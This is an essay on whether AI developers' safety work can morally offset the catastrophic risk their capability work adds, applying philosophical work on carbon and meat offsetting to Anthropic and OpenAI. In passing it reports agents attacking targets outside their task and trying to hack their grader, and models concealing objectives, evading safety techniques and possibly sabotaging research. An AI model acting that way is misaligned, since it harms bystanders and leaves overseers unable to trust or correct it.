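# Moral Offsetting of Catastrophic AI Risk: Whether Developers' Safety Work Can Make Up for the Risk They Add

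## Moral offsetting and the claim made for AI developers

Some people argue that a company may keep building more powerful artificial intelligence (AI), even though this makes a worldwide catastrophe more likely, if its safety research or political advocacy makes one less likely by at least as much. This is a form of moral offsetting, which means doing a separate good act to make an otherwise wrong act permissible, or to make whoever does it less blameworthy. Philosophers have discussed offsetting for smaller harms, chiefly those of air travel and meat, and most of them never mention AI. Their discussion of travellers who buy carbon credits is still relevant to AI companies, because the defence of those companies also weighs what is added against what is prevented, but counts the risk of human extinction instead of tonnes of carbon.

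### From flights to meat

In *Carbon offsetting ≠ moral offsetting* (2019), a post on his blog Vacchablogga, the philosopher Thomas Foerster defines carbon offsetting as doing something that raises carbon emissions, such as taking a flight, and then doing something else that lowers them by as much or more, such as giving money to a charity that works to cut emissions. Offsetting is appealing because, if the charity succeeds, the air ends up holding no more carbon than if the traveller had stayed at home.

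The "moral equivalence thesis", as Baras (2022) calls it in *Carbon Offsetting*, is the view that emitting and offsetting together are morally equivalent to not emitting at all. He finds that an influential argument for this view rests on two premises, and he rejects both. The empirical premise is that emitting plus offsetting has the same net result as not emitting. The normative premise is that, with emissions, the net result is what matters morally.

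His division applies to AI almost unchanged, though he does not apply it there himself. Anyone who defends a developer by pointing to its safety work needs two premises. The empirical premise is that the developer's activities, taken together, leave the risk of catastrophe no higher than it would have been without them. The normative premise is that this total is what counts, however the developer arrived at it. Either premise can be false even if the other is true.

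Moral offsetting extends the idea of carbon offsetting to other harms. Foerster's *Moral Offsetting* (2019) opens with Jeff, who used to avoid meat because of what meat production does to animals. He then calculated that eating meat for a year would do as much harm as a $200 donation to animal welfare charities would prevent. He would much rather pay than abstain, so he now eats meat and gives $200 more each year than he otherwise would, hoping that the donations morally make up for the harm. Foerster assumes for the example that eating meat harms animals and is wrong without an offset, but his general points do not depend on this.

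Critics of carbon offsets had already used the comparison to discredit them. Foerster mentions a parody website, now defunct, that likened carbon offsets to offsets for cheating on one's partner. In *Moral Offsetting* (2015), a post on the blog Practical Ethics, the philosopher Neil Levy argued that carbon is easy to measure, but that it is hard to say what counts as a moral transgression, or what kind and size of donation would make up for it. A risk of extinction is a single quantity, as carbon is, but nobody has an instrument to measure it.

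### What counts as moral offsetting

Let B be the bad act and G the good one. Foerster distinguishes two things that G might do for B, and defines them roughly as follows:

- G offsets the *wrongness* of B if and only if B done alone is wrong, while B and G done together are permissible.
- G offsets the *blameworthiness* of B if and only if B alone would leave the agent a morally worse person than doing neither act would, while B and G together would not.

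If Jeff's donation offsets the wrongness of his meals, he does nothing wrong in eating them. If it offsets only the blameworthiness, he may still act wrongly every time he eats meat, but he is no worse a person overall. Both definitions describe total offsetting. Foerster also allows for partial offsetting, in which G makes B less wrong, or its agent less bad, without removing all of the wrongness or blame.

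For an AI developer, the definition based on wrongness concerns whether the company may train its next model, while the one based on blameworthiness concerns how to judge the people who train it. People affected by the model will mostly care about whether training it is wrong.

The definitions let in too many cases, so Foerster adds three conditions. The Harm Condition requires that B be harmful even when the agent also does G. Without it, picking a child up from soccer practice would "offset" dropping her off, because leaving her there would be wrong if the parent never came back but is fine if the parent does. No theory of offsetting is needed to justify this, since a child whose parent comes back hasn't been harmed. Jeff's meals, by contrast, harm animals whether or not he gives to charity.

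This condition is awkward to apply to risk. For Foerster, an event harms someone if it makes things go worse for them, on the whole, than if it had not happened. On this account, a developer that endangers everyone harms no one if the danger never materialises. Foerster notes that, to cover harmless wrongs such as secretly breaking a promise, the condition could instead require only that B violate a *pro tanto* duty (one that holds unless something weightier overrides it) even when done with G. He prefers the harm version because he finds the notion of harm clearer. The duty version seems to fit gambles with other people's lives better, since such a gamble looks wrong even when no one is harmed.

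The Avoidability Condition requires that the agent could do G without doing B. This excludes a rescue in which someone is blocking the path to five people in danger, and the only way past is to step on his foot. Stepping on his foot for no reason would be wrong, but stepping on it to save five people is permissible. The rescuer cannot save them any other way, whereas Jeff can send his $200 and skip the meat. Foerster thinks that candidate cases of offsetting are morally questionable largely because the good act was available without the bad one.

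The Motivation Condition requires the agent to do G in order to offset B. Foerster offers no separate counterexample for it and admits that it is less obviously necessary than the other two. Jeff meets the condition, but a man who had always given $200 a year and never connected the gift with his dinner would not. Neither would a developer that made its models safer only because customers pay more for reliable products.

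Foerster includes motive mainly because it affects praise and blame. If Jeff gives purely to balance his own moral record, he may earn no credit for giving, and then has nothing to offset the blame for eating meat. If he gives because he does not want to leave the world worse than he found it, he is moved at least partly by concern for animals and earns some credit. Foerster concludes that a good enough act, done at least partly for the right reasons, can offset blameworthiness even if no act can offset wrongness. He takes no side between moral theories on whether wrongness can be offset, and he finds that even consequentialists, who judge acts by their results, disagree about it.

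The definitions also do not specify which good acts can offset which bad ones. Foerster lists four restrictions that a believer in offsetting might adopt. The two acts might have to concern similar subjects, so that a gift to a malaria charity could not offset Jeff's meat-eating. The consequences of doing G might have to be at least as good as those of not doing B. The moral reason for G might have to be as strong as the reason against B, or even two or three times as strong. Someone who thinks doing harm is worse than allowing it would then deny that preventing an equal amount of harm is enough. Finally, G might have to go beyond duty, since Jeff cannot offset eating meat by not murdering people. Safety work fits the first restriction well, because it addresses the same danger that the developer's other work increases. The other three are harder to meet, and a developer cannot meet them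 just by showing that it does a lot of safety research.

### The risk that developers impose

Foerster treats the harm from Jeff's meals as certain, whereas the harm from AI may never happen. *Catastrophic risk* is the probability of human extinction or of harm on a comparable scale, and *risk imposition* is raising other people's probability of harm, whether or not the harm follows. A drunk driver who gets home without hitting anyone has still imposed a risk on everybody he passed. Those people faced a *prospect*, meaning the possible outcomes and their probabilities given the evidence available when he set off, so his safe arrival does not improve it.

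*Capability work* makes AI systems more powerful. It includes training them, scaling them up, and the commercial deployment that pays for both. *Safety work* aims to lower the risk from AI through research, safeguards on a developer's own models, or advocacy for protective policy. The two are not always easy to separate. *Core views on AI safety* (2023), a strategy statement by Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, describes a long debate in the field over reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's judgements of its answers. People disagreed about whether this "really" was safety research, since it also made models more commercially valuable. Anthropic believed that it was. Such work may count both as adding risk and as offsetting it.

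Let *p* be the risk of catastrophe that people would face without the developer, *a* the risk that its capability work adds, and *s* the risk that its safety work removes. People then face a risk of *p* + *a* − *s*, and the offsetting claim is that *s* is at least as large as *a*. As a hypothetical example, if *p* is 10 percent and the developer adds two percentage points and removes three, the resulting risk is 9 percent. The value of *a* depends on the *baseline*, the situation against which the developer's conduct is compared. If a rival would have built the same system a month later, *a* may be small.

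There are two reasons to think that *a* is above zero: a more powerful model can do more damage if it acts against its makers' intentions or someone misuses it, and each company's advances press the others to hurry. Developers themselves describe the danger in strong terms. In October, Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction* that Anthropic had warned investors, in the prospectus for its share sale, that the technology it sells could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". A month earlier, Evan Hubinger, who leads the company's alignment science team, had put the chance that AI kills all humans within the next decade at more than 10 percent. He was responding to the resignation of a colleague, Jacob Coxon, which Nolan (2026) describes in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”*. Hubinger added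 that Anthropic does not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence, meaning AI far more able than people, as Stanciuc (2026) also reports in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*.

Paul Christiano, who joined the board of OpenAI, Anthropic's chief rival, in the same week, shares this worry. He wrote that he expects people to lose control of superintelligence permanently if they build it without more robust alignment, according to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026).

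These statements show that the developers themselves regard a catastrophe as a real possibility, so nobody could excuse them on the ground of ignorance. They do not show how much risk each developer adds. Hubinger's figure is for AI as a whole, and a person could sincerely hold it while thinking that his own employer adds nothing. A risk factor in a prospectus is also partly a legal precaution, though the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, thought that the company had downplayed the danger in the filing.

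### Four versions of the claim

Developers do several kinds of safety work, and each kind supports a different claim. For analysis, this report separates four claims: that a developer's safeguards contain the danger from its own models, that other people use its research, that it displaces a less careful rival, and that it wins better policy. The companies usually combine them. Most of the clearest statements come from Anthropic, which has written more than most developers about why it builds technology it considers dangerous.

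The claim about safeguards is the most modest. In February 2026 Anthropic published the first Risk Report under version 3 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's rules for handling dangerous capabilities. In the report, the company assessed how far its systems pose catastrophic risks, given their capabilities and its mitigation measures. The claim concerns the size of *a* with the safeguards in place, and safeguards can at most reduce *a* to zero. A developer whose safeguards worked perfectly would have no harm left to offset, like the parent who collects the child from practice.

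Safeguards may not reach that far. The research organisation GovAI, in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, judged such reports valuable for transparency but observed that they still rely largely on self-reporting. Anthropic acknowledged in its prospectus that capabilities may "advance more rapidly" than its ability to develop and implement the matching safety measures, a passage Mills (2026) highlights in *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks*. Nolan reports that executives at Anthropic and OpenAI reply that more powerful models also seem better at following their users' intentions most of the time. But Nolan notes that the consequences can be more severe when such models do not follow them.

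Research that other people use can do more, because *s* may then exceed any risk the developer adds. If one company finds a way to stop models from deceiving their overseers and publishes it, every other company's models may become less dangerous. In its 2023 statement, Anthropic said it had released a steady stream of safety research that it believed had "broad value for the AI community", and that a key goal was to speed up safety work differentially. If safety turned out to be hard but achievable, it said, its main contribution would be to find safe ways of training powerful systems and to spread them. If safety turned out to be essentially unsolvable, it would gather the evidence and warn the world's institutions so that they could prevent the development of dangerous AI.

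In the same statement, Anthropic argued that the most important safety research needs frontier models, the most capable ones of their day. It conceded that this forces a trade-off, since safety research might itself hasten the deployment of dangerous technology. For that reason it generally did not publish its capability research. It trained the first Claude in the spring of 2022, chose to use it for safety research before releasing it, and began to deploy it only when the gap between it and the public state of the art had shrunk. The statement is old by the standards of the field, but Anthropic's 2026 documents still refer readers to it. Nolan reports that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has made the related argument that people will need more powerful AI to make later AI safer.

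According to the displacement claim, if powerful AI is coming whatever one company does, a careful company at the frontier may occupy a place that a careless one would otherwise hold. Anthropic comes closest to asserting this in *Claude's Constitution*, which sets out how its models should think and behave. Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues (2026) describe the company's position there as "a calculated bet". They think that if powerful AI will arrive anyway, it is "better to have safety-focused labs at the frontier" than to leave the lead to companies that give safety less weight. This is a claim of net benefit over the alternative, and it does not use the word "offset".

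In version 3.4 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, from July 2026, Anthropic argues that if one developer paused while others went ahead without strong protections, the world could become less safe, because the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace. The company grants that this situation has not yet arisen. Its previous policy had committed it to bring the risk from its own models down to acceptable levels whatever its rivals did. Now it reasons that, for society, "what matters is the risk to the ecosystem as a whole". This is Baras's normative premise applied to risk instead of carbon, and it moves the company from a claim about its own safeguards towards a claim about displacement.

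Some of the company's own staff describe the same reasoning more uneasily. Coxon wrote on leaving that people at Anthropic understand the danger but are "locked in a race to get there first", on the theory that no rival will act as responsibly. Samuel Marks, who leads a team there and was writing in a personal capacity, said that AI companies keep building because of commercial pressure and fear of "less responsible" competitors. *Inside Anthropic's culture clash* (Nolan, 2026) quotes both men and includes a more optimistic account from a company spokesperson. The spokesperson told Nolan that Anthropic has sought "a race to the top on safety", in which AI companies compete on safety, so rivals would stay in the field but behave better.

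Finally, policy advocacy could reduce the risk from every developer at once. Askell and colleagues write that commercial success lets Anthropic study frontier models and have a greater impact on policy and industry norms. Holden Karnofsky of Anthropic, giving his personal views in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026), describes the hope that company practices might provide a minimum standard for regulation. In June 2026, three days after Anthropic confidentially filed to sell shares, the Anthropic Institute recommended that the world preserve "the option to slow or temporarily pause frontier AI development", according to the newsletter essay *The Trillion-Dollar Pause* (2026). Pachocki has also favoured binding rules that would slow all the companies together.

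None of them says that advocacy makes up for the risk their companies add, and a recommendation removes no risk until somebody acts on it. Mowshowitz reads Anthropic's prospectus as a sign that the company will not slow down by itself and will do most of what it proposes for pacing AI only if the whole industry does the same.

Calling any of this offsetting is therefore an interpretation. Jeff grants that his meals would be wrong without the donation, whereas Anthropic makes no such concession about its models. Its founders told prospective shareholders that they had started the company largely to help the world gain AI's benefits and avoid its dangers. Ortutay (2026), in *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI*, observes that the company presents even the share sale as a step towards reducing the risk. This reasoning is closer to a lesser-evil justification,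 which defends a harmful act as necessary to prevent a much greater harm. Unfamiliarity with moral offsetting is unlikely to explain the omission, because Amanda Askell, the first-named author of the constitution, had discussed the idea in a 2016 blog post that Foerster cites.

The interpretation fits the research and advocacy versions fairly well, because in those the company does one thing that adds risk and another that removes it. It fits the displacement version badly, because building the frontier model has to do both. The net benefit is also disputed. Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at OpenAI, told Nolan that many researchers he knows consider Anthropic the company most likely to get everyone killed. His account is secondhand and includes no estimate of *a* or *s*, but Anthropic's public case for a net benefit doesn't include one either.

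Anthropic argues that selling Claude pays for its work on frontier models, that this work makes its safety research possible, and that commercial success gives it a voice in policy. If each of these steps is necessary, the company is more like the rescuer who has to step on someone's foot than like Jeff, who could have sent the $200 and stayed a vegetarian.

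## Whether safety work depends on capability work

Foerster's rescuer defends stepping on a man's foot by saying that she had no other way to reach the five people she saved. This is a lesser-evil justification rather than an offset, because she doesn't claim that saving the five makes up for the harm. The justification requires the harm to be necessary, meaning that she could not have reached the five without it, and proportionate, meaning that it prevents something much worse. She must also use the least harmful means that work, so if treading on his foot is enough, she may not break his leg.

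These conditions change how to calculate a developer's effect on risk. If it does both kinds of work, people face a risk of *p* + *a* − *s*, where *p* is the risk without the developer, *a* is the risk its capability work adds, and *s* is the risk its safety work removes. Let *s*₀ be the risk that the same staff could remove by doing safety work alone, which would leave *p* − *s*₀. Compared with safety work alone, adding capability work lowers the risk only if *a* is smaller than *s* − *s*₀. In the earlier hypothetical example, both kinds of work together lowered the risk from 10 percent to 9. But if the staff could have removed two points through safety work alone, the risk would have been 8 percent, so adding capability work left it one point higher.

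Developers usually make a different comparison. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, a November essay on Anthropic's current strategy, chief executive Dario Amodei (2026) writes that he and his colleagues founded the company on the theory that a company which built AI carefully could leave the overall risk lower than if it did not exist. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith, who helped write Claude's constitution, made a similar comparison when he joined Anthropic in late 2025. He writes in *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic* that he feels worse about the AI landscape when he imagines it without the company. He adds in a footnote that anyone who tries this thought experiment should also imagine what all of the company's staff might be doing instead. The footnote concerns *s*₀, which is the harder quantity to estimate.

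If *s*₀ is close to zero, the developer is in the rescuer's position. Anthropic's case for being in that position rests on four premises: safety research requires frontier models, access to those models requires a frontier company, revenue pays for the safety work, and influence requires taking part in the discussions where decisions are made.

Some safety work depends on capability work in a way that does not support the argument. Anthropic's Frontier Safety Roadmap names security, safeguards, alignment and policy as areas in which the company must improve quickly. It describes the first three as preventing theft or sabotage of Anthropic's models, preventing dangerous use of them, and ensuring that they do not cause harm on their own. This work can only reduce *a*, and a company without models would not need it. Only the policy work, which addresses risks across the industry, and any alignment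 research that other developers can use could justify building the models in the first place.

### What the research needs

In its 2023 strategy statement Anthropic conceded that safety research based on experiments might in principle get by with small models. It gave four reasons for thinking otherwise:

- The most serious problems might appear only in systems of nearly human ability.
- Some safety methods work only on large models. One is Constitutional AI, in which a model learns from a written set of principles, and another is debate between models.
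- Researchers need to see how safety methods and properties change as models grow.
- If large models turn out to be very dangerous, only large models are likely to yield convincing evidence of it.

These are good reasons to study powerful models. It is less clear that they are reasons to build still more powerful ones, and Amodei's recent writing adds to the doubt. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, an essay from September, Amodei (2026) writes that slowing down made little sense in 2023 because the models of the time could not act coherently in the world or deceive anyone to a significant degree. He compares studying their alignment risks to studying human psychology through experiments on bacteria, but he calls today's models "an almost endless gold mine of insight". He thinks that if slowing down gave researchers an extra year or two before AI reaches critical levels of capability, and they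 spent it on alignment, they could greatly reduce the chance of something going seriously wrong.

The company's chief executive now believes that existing models give safety researchers enough to study for a good while. If so, the need for frontier models may justify past training runs but not the next one. The strongest remaining reason for building new models is scale, because a safeguard that works on this year's model may fail on next year's. But researchers need to know how next year's model behaves only if somebody builds it, so this reason depends on others building it anyway.

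A newer form of the argument treats capable models as a tool for safety research as well as its subject. Nolan reports that Anthropic's prospectus describes its models as doing more and more of its research, including safety research. Carlsmith thinks the field depends on this. He describes the most promising plan he knows for making superintelligence safe as either getting lucky or getting AIs to solve the problem. If he is right, capability work could raise *s* a great deal, and no outsider with weaker models could match that increase.

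The same documents also give reasons not to rely on it. Anthropic warned investors that misaligned models used inside the company could undermine the research they carry out or introduce flaws into their successors' training. It added that its models have become better at getting around some safety techniques, including by concealing their objectives, and that its ability to measure alignment "may decline as a result". Carlsmith expects people to find it harder and harder to evaluate the work of such systems, and allows that some of the systems may be working against them. A rescuer normally controls her own steps, but a developer adds *a* now by building the models and gets a larger *s* only if those models turn out to be trustworthy.

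### Access without building

Some researchers who need a frontier model can work outside the company that made it. In September Amodei committed Anthropic to giving outside evaluators continuous access of the kind employees have. He gave METR, an independent organisation that tests AI systems, as an example. The evaluators are to check whether the company follows its safety practices, report incidents, and help assess the alignment of its training processes and finished models. They had begun work by November. Amodei writes that a White House accord had called for similar steps across the industry.

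Outsiders had already produced important findings. One of Amodei's two reasons for changing his mind about the pace of AI is an incident involving OpenAI and the AI platform Hugging Face, in which a swarm of AI agents attacked targets unrelated to their task and tried to hack the program that graded them. He cites METR's investigation, published in August 2026, for the agents' behaviour. METR did not have to train a competing model to investigate, but it did need somebody else to have trained one.

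Anyone can download an open-weight model, so a university group can retrain it, examine its internal workings and publish the results without a company's permission. This is enough to test many methods, but it doesn't show what an unreleased system does inside the company training it. Outside evaluators can see that only for as long as the company lets them in, and they don't decide how the company trains its next model.

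People can analyse the dangers of AI from outside a developer, but deciding what a particular model learns has to happen where people train it. Carlsmith's career includes both kinds of work. He wrote his studies of power-seeking and scheming AI, and much of his thinking on how to solve alignment, while at Open Philanthropy, a grant-maker that builds no models. He then left to help design Claude's character, because he wanted closer contact with the practical side of frontier development and with the people most likely to use alignment methods.

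Carlsmith words this carefully, saying that frontier companies are "uniquely and/or unusually well-positioned" to do certain good things, such as sharing their research on frontier models with everyone, demonstrating frightening behaviour, switching to automated alignment research at the right time, and supporting the right regulations and pauses. A rescuer who is unusually well placed to use the path with the man on it may still have another path. For most items on Carlsmith's list, the evidence supports the view that insiders have a real advantage and that *s*₀ is well above zero.

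### The business trip that pays for the offset

The claim about revenue has an exact counterpart in the philosophy of carbon offsets. In *The moral inefficacy of carbon offsetting*, John, Askell and Wilkinson say that travellers who offset their flights could nearly always give the same money and stay at home. A footnote gives one exception, a traveller who can afford the offset only because her business trip pays very well. They expect such cases to be uncommon and doubt that these count as offsetting, because the traveller is simply choosing the lesser evil. Askell is also an author of Claude's constitution, and its argument about revenue has the same structure as the business trip example, on a very large scale.

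If a company needs capability work to do safety work, it is like a traveller who must take a trip to earn the money she donates to offset it. This helps the company in one respect, since nobody can object that the traveller should have donated the money and stayed home. But the trip is necessary only until she can afford the donation. If she has already earned enough, she needs another justification for her next flight.

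According to Mowshowitz, who read the prospectus in October, Anthropic had raised $141 billion and still had $131 billion on hand. It had a positive cash flow of $3.9 billion in the first half of the year. Money on that scale could pay for a very large safety research programme for many years, but it came mostly from investors, who were paying for a share in future sales. Mowshowitz also puts the company's commitments to buy computing power at roughly $800 billion, which it could not meet if it stopped selling models. But a company that no longer meant to compete at the frontier would not need most of that computing power, so the commitments aren't evidence that safety research needs the revenue.

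The law allows Anthropic's directors to spend money on safety that they could have spent on growth. As a public benefit corporation, Anthropic must balance its stockholders' financial interests against the interests of the people its conduct affects and against a stated public purpose. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) gives that purpose as the responsible development and maintenance of advanced AI for humanity's long-term benefit. The directors would find it harder to justify giving up development altogether, because the stated purpose includes it.

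The offset also depends on how much of the fee reaches the charity. If a traveller donates a tenth of what she earns, that tenth has to justify the whole flight. Amodei says that Anthropic has always devoted "a substantial fraction" of its efforts to studying and addressing the risks of AI and informing the public about them, but he gives no figure. Meanwhile, philanthropy paid for Carlsmith's team at Open Philanthropy for nearly seven years. Donors are unlikely to buy computing power on the scale that frontier training requires, so the funding premise holds for experiments of that size. It looks false for conceptual work, evaluation and research on existing models.

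### A seat at the table

When a recruit chooses Anthropic because of some responsible practice, Amodei asks them to explain this to the companies they turned down. After a few such explanations, he says, the other companies nearly always take an interest in the practice. Customers and the press sometimes have a similar effect. In his view, this drives the race to the top, and he says it works better for a company in the lead.

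Amodei acknowledges that a company that is ahead "also accelerates the field", so the position that gives Anthropic its influence over *s* also helps raise *a*. In a footnote, however, he observes that the race to the top still works to some extent for a company that is not leading. This matters for the lesser-evil defence because it means there is a less harmful, though weaker, route to influence.

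Amodei's September essay is some evidence that running a leading AI company brings influence. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) notes that Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk of SpaceX both responded favourably to its proposals, but he draws the opposite conclusion. He agrees with Amodei that commercial incentives can drive companies into a race to the bottom, but points out that Amodei's own company was winning the race and preparing to sell shares. He doubts that people in that position should set the pace, and wants regulation to change what the market rewards. In his view, a company's influence is partly a by-product of the problem, and legislators could act without giving it any.

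Carlsmith considers a related worry, that people who want to restrain AI development should work outside the companies, which have strong incentives to resist restraint. He isn't convinced, because a company can promote restraint by sharing credible evidence of danger or supporting good rules. But he is wary of any story in which Anthropic does good things at a significant cost to its commercial success. Influence that depends on staying competitive is least useful when the right advice would be to stop. Amodei replies that Anthropic has repeatedly given up revenue or much of its lead for the sake of its mission.

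### Proportion and less harmful means

Even if the necessity argument succeeds and *s*₀ is zero, the developer still has to show that the harm is proportionate to the benefit. The rescue saves five lives and leaves one person with a sore foot. In the hypothetical example, the developer adds two points of catastrophic risk and removes three points of risk of the same catastrophe. That is enough for someone who only wants the total risk to fall, but the ratio of benefit to harm is much lower than the one that makes the rescue easy to accept. A smaller margin may be enough, though, when the people put at risk are also the ones who benefit, as with a patient in surgery.

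Actual risk estimates do not help determine the ratio. Nolan reports that Amodei has put the probability that AI destroys humanity at between 10 and 25 percent, but this figure, like Hubinger's, covers AI as a whole. Carlsmith's own estimate is also in double digits, and he thinks Anthropic has a serious chance of causing the extinction or disempowerment of humanity, or of playing an important part in it. He still judges the company net positive in expectation, but says he is less sure of this than he would like to be.

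Amodei counts cures for major diseases and rapid economic growth among the reasons to build AI, but these benefits belong to a different defence, since a lesser-evil justification depends on the harm an act prevents. Carlsmith also denies that such benefits, though serious, currently justify the existential risk of developing superintelligence. In his view, the only viable justifications appeal to the possibility that someone else will develop it anyway. He adds that everyone could, in principle, solve this problem by holding off until people understand far better how to develop it safely. No single company can bring that about, so each company acting alone faces a real necessity that would disappear if they all held off.

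A developer has less harmful options, such as training a model and studying it without selling it, following the frontier at a distance, or slowing down. Carlsmith thinks Anthropic should perhaps, at some point, drop out of the race unilaterally and turn to advocacy or to alignment research that it publishes. Amodei considers a halt to AI development infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might then build AI first, but he wants to slow development. He wrote in September that recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds its own successors, "must be pursued very carefully, if at all". On Mowshowitz's reading of the prospectus, this process is the core of Anthropic's business plan, and the company expects to lose to its rivals without it. If he is right, Anthropic is relying on one of the most dangerous ways to earn the revenue that supposedly makes its safety work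 possible.

### If the safety work could stand alone

A developer, then, could probably do much of its safety work without its capability work. To the extent that it could, the lesser-evil defence no longer applies, and the developer is in the same position as Jeff, who could give his $200 and also not eat the meat. Foerster says that consequentialists disagree about Jeff's arrangement depending on which outcomes they compare.

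Assume for simplicity that all the safety work is separable and that only catastrophic risk matters. With the same figures as before, the risk is 10 percent if the company does neither kind of work, 12 if it only builds, 9 if it does both, and 7 if it does only safety work.

Possibilists hold that an act is permissible if and only if it belongs to the best set of acts that the agent *could* perform. On this view, it is wrong for Jeff to eat meat, however much he donates, because he could be a vegetarian and donate anyway. Similarly, the company could reduce the risk to 7 percent without doing any capability work, so building AI is wrong even if the company also does a lot of safety research.

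Actualists compare what *would* happen if the agent did the act with what would happen if the agent did not. If Jeff gave up meat, he would keep his $200, so eating meat and giving the money is no worse than the alternative. Likewise, if the company would close its safety teams when it stopped building, the risk is 9 percent if it builds and 10 percent if it stops, so building is permissible. If it would instead continue enough safety work to remove two points, the risk if it stops is 8 percent, so building is wrong. Building is therefore permissible only for the company that cares less about safety. Foerster says that some philosophers see such implications as a reason to reject actualism.

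John and colleagues limit the actualist's permission further. Their example is a miser who knows he will give to charity only if he first behaves badly and feels guilty. He can now bring about his later generosity only by behaving badly, so an actualist may let him do so. The permission lapses if he can simply donate today. A board with $131 billion on hand can pay for safety research today. It might reply that investors and staff would desert a company that had stopped building. If so, that limits what the company could do, and even a possibilist must take it into account. Commercial pressure that only makes the directors unwilling doesn't limit what the company could do. An individual employee is in a different position because he really can't control the company's plans. Carlsmith relies on this when he says that working at Anthropic could be right for him even if the company does more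 harm than good, provided that his own work there does good.

Satisficing consequentialists require an agent to do enough good, which may be less than the most possible. Foerster separates a global version, which assesses everything a person does in a lifetime, from a local one, which assesses each act by itself. On the global version, enough good elsewhere can make a harmful act permissible, so offsetting can work. On the local version, safety research at the same lab does not make a training run that adds two points of risk any better.

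Whether offsetting works also depends on what counts as enough. John and colleagues argue that a single threshold for all decisions would be absurd, because it would permit arson in a sufficiently happy world. If the threshold instead depends on the available options, offsetting typically fails again. The company can do the safety research without building, and building raises the risk by two points whether or not it does the research.

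Rule consequentialists judge acts by the rules that would do the most good, and Foerster thinks this view might justify offsetting. If people *complied* perfectly, a rule requiring the good act without the bad one would arguably do more good than a rule allowing offsets. If they only *accepted* the rules and often fell short, a less demanding rule might do more good because more people would follow it. AI companies might be more willing to follow a rule that let them build as long as they removed more risk than they added, compared with a rule against building. But each company would then have to estimate its own *a* and *s*, with billions of dollars depending on the answer.

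## Preventing a harm, compensating for it, or helping someone else

Consequentialists judge a developer by the total effect of what it does. Most other moral theories also consider who suffers the harm and who gets the benefit, so under them a developer could lower the total risk and still act wrongly. John and colleagues illustrate this with two cases. In Carbon Offset, Nikita flies from London to Thailand for a holiday and pays an organisation to plant enough trees to absorb the greenhouse gases from her flight. In Arsonist's Indulgence, Marvin, who loves fires, burns down a house with a family of six inside. He then gives a large sum to an organisation that makes new buildings in poor countries safer from fire, which prevents at least as many similar deaths.

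Many people think that Nikita's trees make her flight permissible, but almost nobody thinks that Marvin's gift excuses the fire. The flight does far less harm. John and colleagues estimate that it will cause 0.0009 expected deaths this century, or the loss of about two weeks of life. But Nikita and Marvin each do something harmful and then something at least as beneficial, hoping that the good act will make the harmful one permissible. If the cases differ in more than scale, the difference must lie in how the good act relates to the harm.

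### Catching the brick

John and colleagues sort offsets by that connection, using the example of Hiroki, who drops a brick over Gemma's foot.

- *Harm prevention*: he catches the brick before it hits her.
- *Compensation*: the brick breaks a bone in her foot, and he pays her hospital bills and helps her around the house.
- *On-target help to others*: he gives to Steel Toes International, a fictional charity that protects bricklayers' feet.
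- *Off-target help to others*: he gives to UNICEF, which helps different people with different problems.

If Hiroki catches the brick, nobody gets hurt, and a moral theory can permit the drop and the catch together. Otherwise the brick breaks Gemma's foot, and Hiroki owes her the hospital bills. Refusing to pay would wrong her again, but paying does not make it permissible to have hurt her. Helping bricklayers would not even compensate her. John and colleagues conclude that on standard non-consequentialist theories, only harm prevention can make an otherwise wrong act permissible. They also formally prove that anyone who accepts even one on-target offset must give up some other very plausible principle.

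Foerster would not call catching the brick moral offsetting, because no harm remains. Marvin's gift prevents deaths by fire, so it meets the similarity restriction on Foerster's list, but it still excuses nothing.

Askell questioned the importance of similarity in a blog post, *Can we offset immorality?* (2016). She argued that if offsetting works because it leaves the world better off overall, then someone who has harmed animals may give $30 to a charity for humans instead of $50 to one for animals, as long as the smaller gift does as much good. She and her later co-authors suggest that similarity matters only indirectly, because people who have caused a certain kind of harm should signal that they oppose it, and preventing similar harms is a good way to do so. A developer that pays for alignment research sends such a signal, but this does not protect anyone from the developer's own models.

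### Carbon, meat and the weather

The philosopher John Broome defended carbon offsets as harm prevention in *Climate Matters* (2012). He reasoned that the climate responds to the total amount of greenhouse gas in the air, so someone who adds a tonne and removes a tonne does no harm. William MacAskill took the same view in *Doing Good Better* (2015). Foerster, writing on Vacchablogga, compares a carbon offset to repairing a car with bad brakes. Driving the car unrepaired is wrong because it is likely to hurt somebody. The repair makes driving permissible by preventing the injuries, not by producing a benefit that outweighs them.

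MacAskill treats meat differently. The animals Jeff eats suffer no matter how much he gives to charity, and his $200 spares other animals. According to Schwarz, in *Effective Altruistism and ethical consumerism*, MacAskill rejects meat offsets even if they would leave less animal suffering in total. So his position depends on carbon offsets preventing the harm.

Broome's own later work gives a reason to doubt that they do. The atmosphere is chaotic, meaning very small changes grow into large ones. In 2019 Broome argued that a single Sunday drive will change when and where typhoons form decades later. John and colleagues apply this to offsets. Burning fuel over the Atlantic in May sets off one series of weather changes, and planting trees in the Congo Basin in June sets off another, which does not cancel the first.

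*Carbon Offsets and Shifting Harms* (Elson, 2024) gives a simplified example. If a traveller stays at home, a tornado hits Sumaiya in 2057. If he flies and buys no offset, tornadoes hit Jessica in 2027 and Alex in 2087. If he flies and buys an offset, only Jessica is hit. There is one tornado, as there would have been if he had stayed at home, but the offset has done nothing for Jessica. The offset is on-target help to others, like Marvin's gift.

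There are exceptions, such as the filter John and colleagues mention, which catches carbon in a factory's smokestack. Stefánsson, in *Should I offset or should I do more good?*, imagines a driver who sees his neighbour about to make the same trip in a similar car and pays him to stay at home. Ordinary offsets are not like this, and Stefánsson thinks they must therefore compete with other ways of helping people. He calculates that offsetting an average American's lifetime emissions, which may cost $6,000, saves at most seven years of life in total. The same sum given to a malaria charity would save one or two lives.

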